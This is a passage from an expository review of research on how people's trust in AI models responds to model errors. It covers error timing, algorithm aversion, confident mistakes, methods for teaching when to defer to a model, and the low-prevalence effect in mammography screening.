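Anthis and colleagues expected the same but found no significant difference. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones (p = 0.16). This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because a difference of five percentage points in confidence changes the expected payoff by only 2.5 cents when success pays $0.50, and the experiment could not rule out a difference of that size.

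The study also found some hints of an effect. Errors on easy diagrams lowered people's ratings of how useful AI would be to them more than errors on hard diagrams did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who saw five on hard ones. The researchers had not planned the second analysis, so it needs repeating.

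Outside the laboratory, the kind of mistake affected whether people wanted to use a chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were on a related subject, such as where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Of the parents who saw the more reasonable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw stranger ones.

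Parents rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as highly useful, so some of those who turned it down may have lost a good source of advice. This could be algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the alternative.

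## Early errors, late errors and lost trust

Suppose the model misjudges two of the clerk's first 40 claims. A clerk who keeps a tally will estimate its error rate at about 5%, whether the mistakes come on claims 1 and 2 or on claims 39 and 40. Most people don't keep a tally, and several experiments have tested how the timing of errors affects their conclusions when the number of errors stays the same.

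### Insects that only experts could check

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 111 people the same 40 photographs of insects and spiders, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier. Of these labels, 19 were right and 21 were wrong. About half of the participants saw all the right labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. After every five images, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 7. Half of the participants had studied entomology at university for at least a year. The others, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

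The order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Nobody told them which labels were wrong, and most couldn't tell by looking, so even twenty-one mistakes in a row had little effect on them. In the same way, a clerk who has never learned what a forged receipt looks like could watch the model approve a dozen forgeries and think it had made no mistakes.

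The experts could see the mistakes, and their trust depended a good deal on whether the mistakes came early or late. Those who saw the right labels first started with high trust and lowered it once the errors began. Those who saw the wrong labels first started with low trust and mostly stayed there, although the last 19 labels were all correct. Only eight of these 27 people said their trust had risen, while 11 said they did not trust the system at all. One noticed the improvement but wrote that the earlier mistakes "were too scandalous".

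These experts evidently lost trust more easily than they regained it. But those who saw the right labels first reported higher trust on average partly because the classifier made no mistakes for nearly half their session. On the final questionnaire, the effect of order narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The classifier was also wrong more often than right, so the experts who stayed distrustful were not far off about its overall record. The study recorded only opinions, because nobody had to make a decision based on the labels.

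Another experiment suggests that training makes people react more strongly to single cases. *Training and AI Aversion* reports that trained people gave an AI's advice slightly more weight than untrained people with the same experience. The trained people also cut that weight more sharply after the AI did badly on a case, and raised it after the AI outperformed them. An expert's reliance may therefore depend more on which cases come up.

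### Strengths first or weaknesses first

*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a bad start changes what people do, which the insect study did not show. The 110 students in the study had to use a tool's output to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. They searched 30 cooking videos with the tool, which recognized actions, objects and places. It recognized some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples. Some students started with four rules that depended on things the tool recognized well and ended with four that depended on things it often got wrong. The other students received the two sets in the opposite order.

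Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first gave fewer wrong answers about the rules, by about half a standard deviation, and took no longer. But they later underestimated the tool's accuracy at recognizing the things it was good at, compared with the other group, and were less sure of their estimates. Nourani, Roy and colleagues conclude that early successes led people to accept the tool's results too readily, while early errors made them rely on themselves and underrate it.

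That is a plausible reading, but the study counted wrong answers about kitchen rules, not how often someone accepted a wrong search result. Students who began with the difficult rules may also have learned early to watch the videos themselves, which would have helped them later whatever they thought of the tool.

The advantage of starting with the strengths was also narrow. The two groups were about equally accurate about the tool's weaknesses. Students' predictions of how the tool would classify particular images were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of the students could see explanations of the tool's results, but these did not remove the effect of order on wrong answers.

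### First impressions and recent ones

Both of these studies took place in a single session, but *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people over three sessions, two days apart. In each session, people searched for housing twice. Only one of the 12 houses shown met every requirement, and people could ask an "intelligent system" to suggest a house. Its advice was either right or wrong for a whole session, and eight groups covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions.

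People whose only good session out of three came first trusted the system more on average than people whose only good session came last (p = 0.013). When two sessions were good, the order made no significant difference. In the group that had a bad session followed by two good ones, trust rose each time, so a bad first session did not permanently damage trust if the system then performed well for long enough.

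Other researchers have found that the most recent error affects trust most. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images as harmful or harmless, for either a military base or a social media site. For some participants the AI made no mistakes, and for others it raised one false alarm, on the first image, the last image or a random one. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last.

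Timing made a larger difference when the error was serious. Trust fell to 2.72 after a serious error at the end, but was 3.35 after a minor one. However, among groups that had seen an error, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the evidence that it depended on severity was weaker (p = 0.08).

Earlier studies also conflict. Freel and colleagues cite one study in which people lost more trust in a robot when it failed at the end of a task, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors damaged trust more at the start. Nourani, Roy and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who found that early errors reduced people's reliance on a model, while late errors reduced it only temporarily.

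Some of this disagreement may come from when researchers ask about trust. In the Berlin simulator, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from an early failure. Suppose an error lowers someone's trust rating by two points, and the loss fades evenly over 20 cases. In a run of 40 cases, an error on the first case lowers the average rating by about half a point but doesn't affect the final rating. An error on the last case lowers the average by 0.05 points and the final rating by the full two points.

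Early errors therefore look more harmful than late ones when a researcher averages the ratings, but less harmful when the researcher asks only at the end. The insect and housing studies mainly averaged ratings, while Freel and colleagues asked at the end. But this difference in method can't be the whole explanation, because many of the insect experts did not regain trust even after 19 correct labels.

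### Betting against a better model

If an early error makes the clerk distrust a good model, the clerk may start rejecting correct advice. The best-known evidence for this danger is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), in which people chose between a statistical model and a less accurate human forecaster.

In their first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They received facts about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how each had ranked among their classmates. One group practised on 15 applicants and then learned how each had ranked. A second group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third saw the model's forecasts and their own, and a fourth had no practice.

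Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

In two further studies, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, which used the business students again, the alternative to the model was an earlier participant's forecasts. The last column of the table compares people who had seen both forecasters' results with people who had not seen the model's. The differences are estimates based on the published test statistics and assume that about half of the people in the two groups combined chose the model.

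| Task | Alternative to the model | People in the study | Human errors in practice, compared with the model's | Fall in the share betting on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | Own forecasts | 361 | 15% larger | About 40 points |
| Airline passengers | Own forecasts | 410 | 97% larger | About 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeated | Own forecasts | 1,036 | 90% larger | About 15 points |
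| Business students | Another person's forecasts | 354 | 15% larger | About 24 points |

In all four studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it. Most of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model outperform the human. When the researchers excluded those who had not, the drop in betting on the model was still significant in three of the four studies. Betting on themselves cost people money. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

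People lost confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes, but mostly kept their confidence in the human forecaster after seeing larger ones. They had also started with very different expectations of the two, which complicates the common interpretation that people are unfair to machines. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place 17 right themselves. In fact, the model placed six right and people placed two.

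Seeing the model perform therefore made people's beliefs about it more accurate. Those who had seen both forecasters expected about 16 perfect answers from the model, still far too many, and about nine from themselves, so by their own estimates the model was the better bet. Yet even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to give a perfect answer, 55% of those who had seen it perform chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

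These studies don't show how people react to an occasional mistake. The business-school model missed by an average of 23 percentiles, so people saw it make repeated errors, and no group saw a model that was nearly always right. In the diagram experiment, bids fell only slightly as the number of errors rose from one to five.

Dietvorst and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because they expect people to use algorithms much more willingly when they don't see them err. That willingness is a problem for an office worried that its clerk checks an AI model's work too little.

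### How well algorithm aversion has held up

The original evidence is fairly solid. The researchers had seen weaker results in similar studies before the first airline experiment, so they repeated that experiment with more than twice as many people and found the effect again. *Replication report resources*, a guide for students planning a replication, puts the difference in this larger study at about 14 percentage points. It also lists a 2021 study by Jung and Seiter, which found an effect of similar size, and describes it as the only published replication of the paper.

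Later studies with other tasks have been less consistent. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people make a series of forecasts and gave them bad advice from an otherwise good advisor. The results did not confirm algorithm aversion, though a study of that size could easily miss a 14-point effect. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found that people judging answers to economics questions did not systematically prefer human answers. This does not contradict the earlier studies, because people with no general dislike of algorithms can still lose faith in one after seeing it fail.

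People's preference for their own judgment over anyone's advice may explain part of the effect, but not all of it. Tse (2024) attributes this alternative explanation to Logg, Minson and Moore, who found that people in some tasks preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. In the business-school studies, people bet on the model more often against another person than against themselves, but seeing the model perform still reduced bets on it when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

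The choice in these studies was also unusually stark because it covered all ten applicants at once. A person who thought the model was right about most of them but wrong about one had no way to act on that view. *Not So Averse After All* (Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz) replaces the usual test, which asks people to give up their own forecast, and describes the evidence for algorithm aversion as mixed. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina) confirms an earlier finding that people are much more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its output, even by a few percent. The clerk has more freedom than that, since he can overrule the model on one claim and follow it on the next, and may be less likely to abandon it altogether.

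### Confident mistakes and slow recovery

Many AI models give a confidence level with their answers, and a confident wrong answer may especially damage trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. People saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had made-up premises, so people could not know the answers and had to rely on the stated confidence.

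The AI's stated confidence was normally a useful guide to whether it was right. It was right 70% of the time, and it stated 45% to 85% confidence when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. But after the first ten questions, the AI gave some people a run of wrong answers with 70% to 100% confidence. It then returned to normal for the rest of the game.

| Confidently wrong answers | Estimated change in the average bet | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 | Average winnings per question after the bad run |
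|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | −0.5 cents (not significant) | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | −0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | −1.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | −1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | −0.9 cents | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

One confident mistake by the model had no clear effect on bets. Five mistakes lowered bets by more than a cent, and bets had not recovered by the last 20 questions. More than five mistakes did not lower bets any further, but winnings kept falling.

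Smaller bets explain only part of the lost winnings. Someone who bets 6.8 cents per question and is right 92% of the time wins about 5.7 cents per question, after subtracting lost bets. The same calculation gives about 3.9 cents when it uses the late bets and accuracy of the group that had seen nine confident mistakes. Roughly half of that drop comes from betting less and half from judging the AI's answers less well. After five mistakes, most of the drop comes from betting less.

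People won as much for a correct judgment as they lost for an incorrect one, so anyone who expected to be right more than half the time would have earned the most on average by betting the full ten cents. By this standard, people bet too little even before the bad run, and the confident mistakes made them even more cautious.

But a smaller bet does not necessarily mean less reliance on the AI, because people could also bet that its answer was wrong. They may instead have lost faith in their own ability to interpret its confidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that right answers given with low confidence reduced bets less than confident mistakes did.

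In a further experiment, the AI made confident mistakes on only one of two kinds of question, trivia or mathematics. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other. In the Berlin experiments, distrust did not spread from the alarm to the diagnoses, but those were separate functions. In the betting game, the AI's stated confidence worked the same way for both kinds of question, so it was reasonable to doubt it on both.

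Trust recovered slowly when measured in questions, but the whole game took less than seven minutes on average. In the housing study, where people had days between sessions, trust recovered after a bad start. A clerk might forget a model's confident mistake over a weekend, though neither experiment tested this directly.

### What a bad start prevents and what it costs

The Berlin experiments and the forecasting studies seem to conflict on whether people should see a model fail, but each could detect only one kind of harm. The main Berlin test was a wrong diagnosis, so people who had become more suspicious of the model did better. Suspicion made people do worse in the forecasting studies, where the model was always the better choice.

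People in the housing study received both right and wrong advice, so we can look at the two effects together. Tolmeijer and colleagues report how often people in each group asked for advice and how often they submitted the suggested house. Combining these figures for the second session shows how a good or bad first session affected people's later choices.

| Advice in the first session | Asked for advice in the second | Submitted the suggestion when it was wrong | Submitted the suggestion when it was right |
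|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% of searches | 27 of 100 searches (27%) | 47 of 102 searches (46%) |
| Wrong | 57% of searches | 4 of 96 searches (4%) | 35 of 104 searches (34%) |

People followed wrong advice in more than a quarter of searches after a faultless first session, but almost never after a bad one. The difference holds when only each person's first search of the later session is counted (exact test, p ≈ 0.001). This is direct evidence that a clean record can lead to over-reliance, even when people can check the advice by opening a house's details.

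The bad session also seems to have discouraged people from using good advice. They followed correct suggestions in 34% of searches, compared with 46% after a good session, though that difference could be due to chance. Most of it came from people not asking for advice, since those who did ask followed correct suggestions almost as often after a bad session (57%) as after a good one (60%). People who had been misled once apparently got better at rejecting bad suggestions without rejecting many more good ones.

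The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the effect on wrong advice did not recur in the third session. By then, people submitted wrong suggestions in about 6% of searches whether the previous session had been good or bad. They had also got better at the task, finding the right house 92% of the time.

An experiment that tested only wrong advice would have reported a large benefit from the bad first session, and one that tested only right advice would have reported a possible harm. To weigh the two, let q be the share of cases in which the advice is right, w the fall in how often people follow wrong advice, and r the fall in how often they follow right advice. If people always decide correctly when they reject wrong advice and incorrectly when they reject right advice, seeing errors helps when

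(1 − q) × w > q × r

In the housing study, w was about 23 percentage points and r about 12. With these figures, the bad session helps if later advice is right less than about 65% of the time and harms if it is right more often. A better model gives people more good answers that they might reject, so they have to learn more from an error about which answers to doubt. If the model is right in 95% of cases, the bad session helps only if w is more than 19 times as large as r.

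But rejecting correct advice does not always lead to a wrong decision. People who ignored a good suggestion in the housing study could still find the right house by looking through all 12, so the real break-even point was higher than 65%. Likewise, a clerk who sees the model approve a duplicate and then starts opening every file will still pay the valid claims, but will spend five minutes on each file. If the clerk instead starts refusing claims that the model correctly recommends paying, the claimants lose money they were owed.

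## Choosing examples that teach when to rely on a model

People need to know what a good model's mistakes look like to reject them without also rejecting its correct answers. They learn this slowly from random examples. If a model gets 5% of claims wrong, 20 random claims contain one error on average. Only about 26% of clerks who checked 20 claims would see at least two errors, the minimum they would need to notice something the errors had in common.

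A clerk would have to check about 200 claims to see ten errors, which would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes per claim. An office could instead have one person check a large batch once and pick out the few claims that would teach new clerks the most.

### A rule for deferring

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a way to choose such examples. They assumed that people deciding whether to let a model answer for them start with a habit (the "prior"), such as using the model whenever they feel unsure, and then learn lessons from examples. Each lesson consists of an example, the better action for it (use the model or answer alone), and a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply.

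If no lesson applies to a new case, the person follows the habit. If several apply, they vote, and each vote counts in proportion to the similarity between its example and the new case. The person uses the model when

sum of K(z, zᵢ) over lessons for using it > sum of K(z, zᵢ) over lessons for answering alone

where K(z, zᵢ) is the similarity between the new case z and the example zᵢ.

Suppose the clerk normally accepts the model's recommendation. The clerk has learned from a handwritten taxi receipt to check such claims personally, and from a printed hotel bill that the model handles such bills well. A handwritten hotel bill then arrives, with a similarity of 0.8 to the taxi receipt and 0.6 to the printed bill. If both lessons apply, the clerk checks the new bill because it is more similar to the taxi receipt. If a train ticket resembles neither example, the clerk accepts the model's recommendation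 as usual.

The rule draws on research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling experiences like the current one. Erev makes a similar argument about gambles. The rule treats people's skill at the task as fixed, so the only thing teaching can change is when they use the model.

### Choosing the examples one at a time

The method needs cases that have known answers and are not in the model's training data, and an estimate of how likely the person is to get each one wrong. It is better to use the model on a case if the person is at least as likely as the model to get it wrong.

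The algorithm tries every case as the first example, with every possible radius. For each combination, it calculates how many mistakes the person and the model would make together over the whole set if the person learned that lesson. It keeps the lesson that prevents the most mistakes, then chooses the next one in the same way. This is called a greedy algorithm because each step takes the largest immediate gain and no later step revises that choice.

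A lesson with too wide a radius would give bad advice on some cases. In the strictest version, the better action must be the same for every case within the radius as for the example. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the greedy choice then achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement from the best possible set of the same size, provided people learn each lesson exactly as intended.

An algorithm that chooses teaching examples works much better when it has information about where people go wrong. In one simulation, people who relied on the model too much started 16.7 percentage points below the best achievable accuracy. Thirty examples reduced the gap to 6.4 points when the algorithm had information about which cases they tended to get wrong, but only to 13.5 points when it didn't. Lacking information about their starting habits made almost no difference.

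An office would therefore have to test its clerks as well as its model, and find the model's errors before it could teach anyone about them. At a 5% error rate, collecting 50 errors would mean checking about 1,000 claims, which would take 83 hours. If the model erred on one claim in 5,000, the office would have to check about 250,000.

### Nine examples and fifteen questions

In the user study, people answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia and could press a button to let an AI answer instead. During teaching, they first tried each example themselves, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next they saw two contrasting examples, one just inside the lesson's radius and one just outside it, along with ten words typical of passages within the radius. Finally, they wrote down a rule for when to use the AI, and they could reread their rules during the test.

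Mozannar and colleagues used a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on the others. They had first examined one of the best real models for the task, but found "only few and small regions of model error". This is the difficulty with a model that is rarely wrong, and it didn't arise with the simulated AI, which was wrong on eight of the 15 test questions.

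The study had 50 online workers in each of three groups. One group learned from nine examples chosen by the greedy algorithm. Another learned from examples chosen by LIME, an older method that selects examples covering the features most important to a model. The third group had no teaching, but only it could see the AI's answer to each test question. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match.

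| | Greedy examples | LIME examples | No teaching, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share of questions left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

Teaching did not raise the overall score. People who had seen the greedy examples did better on the questions they answered themselves, but they were poor at choosing which ones to give to the AI. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so giving it questions at random would have scored 46.7% on those questions. Their choices scored 50.7%, which was not clearly better.

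They also let the AI answer more questions that it got wrong than the untaught group did. This doesn't establish that the teaching caused over-reliance, because people who could see the AI's answer may have pressed the button only to submit an answer they already agreed with.

Half the people taught with greedy examples wrote rules that named the right topics, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Those who wrote correct rules scored 62.8 overall, and the others scored 53.5. Careful people may both write better rules and answer questions better, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Even people with correct rules scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, so they must often have ignored their own rules.

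### Teaching the task instead

Lai and colleagues instead designed the hotel-review tutorials described in the first section to teach people the patterns that a model uses, so that they could spot fake reviews better themselves. The tutorials highlighted words that the model associated with fake or genuine reviews. "Chicago", for example, suggested a fake, because people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it.

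Two algorithms chose example reviews based on the words they contained. One picked ten reviews that together covered as many important words as possible, and the other made sure that important words came up again several reviews later. Neither used information about whether the model had classified the reviews correctly, so they could not show people when to doubt it.

With 80 people in each group, the chosen examples worked no better than random ones. People who took any of the tutorials classified about 60% of new reviews correctly without help, slightly more than people who took none. In interviews, many who had studied examples said they were matching words from memory. One said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason" for why those words mattered.

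Nearly three-quarters of the people who took a tutorial still called it useful, so an office would learn little by asking its clerks whether their training had helped. Lai and colleagues concluded that the tutorials had not taught people how far to trust the model, and recommended that future tutorials cover the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

### Putting the weak spots into words

Half of the people in the 2021 study had not worked out the right rules, so Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used a language model to write the rules for people. They first recorded how people decided with and without an AI's help. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases where people used the AI when they should have ignored it or ignored it when they should have used it.

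The language model writes a description of a group based on 15 cases from inside it and five from outside. The algorithm then finds the outside case that best fits the description and the inside case that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for both. In one example, a group of road images showed empty highways at night, but the first description didn't mention that the highways were empty. The language model added this after the algorithm found a similar image of a busy city street.

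The algorithm requires each group to have a minimum size, which was 1% of all cases in the researchers' tests. If a model has a 5% error rate, a group that small could contain a fifth of its errors, but a weakness affecting one case in 1,000 would be too small to form its own group.

The researchers tried the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, and in the other they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Some people also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI during the test. "Practice only" means that people tried examples from a different algorithm and learned the right answers, but saw no descriptions.

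| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI and practice only | 80.4% | – |
| With AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correcting for multiple comparisons). Because practice alone did not produce a significant gain, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues suggest that the improvement was not due only to familiarity with the task. But the lessons beat practice alone by only 2.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance, so it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed.

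The lessons made no difference on the exam questions, and recommendations without lessons may have done harm, although that result was not significant after the correction. People and the AI were about equally good at finding traffic lights, so knowing which images to leave to the AI could help. On the exam questions, however, the AI was about 20 points better than people working alone. Telling people that the AI is weak in a subject helps little if they would do no better themselves. The AI's explanations also sometimes included statements of uncertainty, which may already have warned people about some of its mistakes.

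### Does the model have weak spots to teach?

The failure with exam questions led to a follow-up. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked whether language models' errors form groups large enough to teach. They measured each group in two ways:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all of the model's errors

error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

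Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, including 10 of the 30 claims in foreign currencies. The foreign-currency group's coverage is 10/50, or 20%. Its error ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, which means the model errs on a third of these claims.

The researchers grouped 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required, and looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, containing 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, containing 11.2%. These figures leave out one skill with an accuracy of 0%, which should be the easiest weakness to teach. Teaching people about GPT-4o therefore takes fewer lessons, but a person who learned its one weak spot would still be unprepared for most of its errors. Other ways of grouping the problems might capture more of its errors.

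A cutoff of 0.5 is also much too high for many uses. Stringham and colleagues note that finding the rare failures of a highly accurate model may require a lower cutoff. In the earlier example of a $5 check and a $500 mistake, checking was worthwhile once the model got more than 1.25% of claims wrong, an error ratio of about 0.013. Many groups of claims might exceed that ratio, too many for a clerk to remember.

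Finding the groups automatically was another problem. The researchers had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well generated descriptions matched known weak spots. The 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25 on any set of problems. A simpler method, giving GPT-4o a list of the model's mistakes and asking what they had in common, often scored close to 4. Some of the people in the 2023 study may therefore have learned inaccurate lessons.

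Even so, the same lessons seemed to help when Stringham and colleagues instead measured how well people anticipated the AI's failures. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then studied the 2023 descriptions and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved.

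The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice. Results also varied by subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Practice would not explain falls that large. Participants had apparently applied descriptions to the wrong questions, so teaching people where a model fails can also make them misjudge where it works.

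### Predicting the model's answers

Asking people to predict what a model will do separates what they know about the model from how well they can do the task. But their prediction accuracy can be misleading. If a model is right 95% of the time, someone who knows the true answers and always expects the model to be right will predict its answers correctly 95% of the time without foreseeing any of its errors.

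*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) found that people's predictions of an image classifier's answers most closely resembled those of someone who assumes the classifier will always agree with them. Choosing helpful examples, and adding maps to explain the classifier's decisions, made people better at predicting its errors but slightly worse at predicting its correct answers.

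Overall accuracy could hide such an improvement. Suppose training lets people foresee 30% of a model's errors instead of none, but they now predict 98% of its correct answers instead of all of them. If the model is right 95% of the time, their overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94.6%, although they have learned something useful. Researchers can avoid this by reporting people's accuracy separately for the model's errors and its correct answers.

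Researchers can also change which cases they test people on. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 students to predict how models would classify film reviews and census records. The models were right on about 81% of reviews and 83% of records, so students could have scored that well on a random sample just by knowing the true answers. The researchers instead chose cases so that the model was right on half of them, and made sure the students understood this. A student who always predicted the true answer would then score 50%.

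On this harder test, students averaged 63% for reviews and 71% for census records before they saw any explanations of the models' decisions. Of five kinds of explanation, only one clearly improved predictions for records, and none did for reviews. The experiment had so few students that it could have missed modest benefits, but an unbalanced test could have made students who had noticed nothing about the models' errors look knowledgeable.

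### What balancing does to the error rate

Showing people equal numbers of a model's correct and incorrect answers is useful for testing what they know, but it misleads them about how often the model fails if they treat the cases as typical. For example, if a model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images and a trainer builds a balanced set from all 50 errors and a random 50 of the 950 correct answers, half the cases in the set are errors, although the model's error rate on the full 1,000 is 5%.

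| | Wrong in balanced set | Right in balanced set | Shown error rate | Wrong in all 1,000 | Right in all 1,000 | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry images | 20 | 5 | 80% | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| Sharp images | 30 | 45 | 40% | 30 | 855 | 3% |
| All images | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 | 950 | 5% |

The trainer used every error but only one in 19 of the correct answers, so the set makes errors look far too common. Anyone who knows the true overall error rate can correct for this by using odds, which are the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. For a balanced set:

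true odds = shown odds × true error rate ÷ (1 − true error rate)

For blurry images, the shown odds of an error are 20 to 5, or 4, so the true odds are 4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.21. This is an error rate of 0.21/1.21, or about 17%. The correction works only if the errors in the set are typical of all the model's errors, and likewise for the correct answers.

The set teaches people that blurry images are riskier than sharp ones, but whether they should use the model on blurry images also depends on how often it gets them wrong. Someone who would misclassify 30% of blurry images without the model should ignore it if it misclassifies 80% of them, and use it if it misclassifies 17%. Good examples of where the model fails could therefore lead this person to ignore a model that is more accurate than they are.

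The greedy algorithm has a milder version of this problem. It works out the better action from all the cases, so the advice in each lesson takes the true error rate into account. But it chooses examples by how many mistakes they prevent. If people already trust the model where it is right, most of the examples will come from areas where it does poorly, and a learner who counts them will think the model is worse than it is.

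The simplest remedy is to state the true error rate alongside the examples, preferably for each kind of case. Before the traffic-light task, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues gave people a card stating that the AI was 78% accurate overall but only 62% accurate on images with one to four traffic lights. Each lesson also gave the AI's and people's accuracy on the group it described. But everyone received the card, including people who got no lessons, so we cannot tell from the study whether the figures corrected a false impression. Hase and Bansal had no comparison either, because they told all their students about the balancing.

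The remedy therefore seems to be untested, and it may not be enough. In the speed-dating experiments, a stated accuracy figure had much less influence once people had watched the model at work. People who see 50 vivid mistakes may likewise give them more weight than a number.

Another approach is to choose more cases of a risky kind without looking at whether the model got them right. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, did something similar with an AI that read distorted text. They adjusted the mix of images from four collections until the AI was right half the time overall, without changing its accuracy on any one collection. Their experiment was about when to display the AI's confidence and did not compare ways of teaching.

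For the images in the table, a random sample of 20 blurry ones would contain three or four errors on average, compared with one error in a random sample of 20 images of all kinds. People would see more failures and still get a fair idea of the error rate on blurry images. But this works only if the trainer already knows which kinds of case are risky, and the trainer would still need to tell people how rare those cases are.

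Researchers could test the remedy directly by giving people either random or error-rich examples, telling half of each group the model's true error rate, and then giving everyone the same new cases. If the model were wrong on 5% of those cases, the test would have to be long, because even 100 cases would contain only about five errors.

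## Rare cancers, computer aids and planted test cases

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer also rarely see a cancer, since only about three in every 1,000 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) show one. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

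### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with a cancer, to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an added case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50% and they knew they were in a study.

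The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers, and seven were found by all six.

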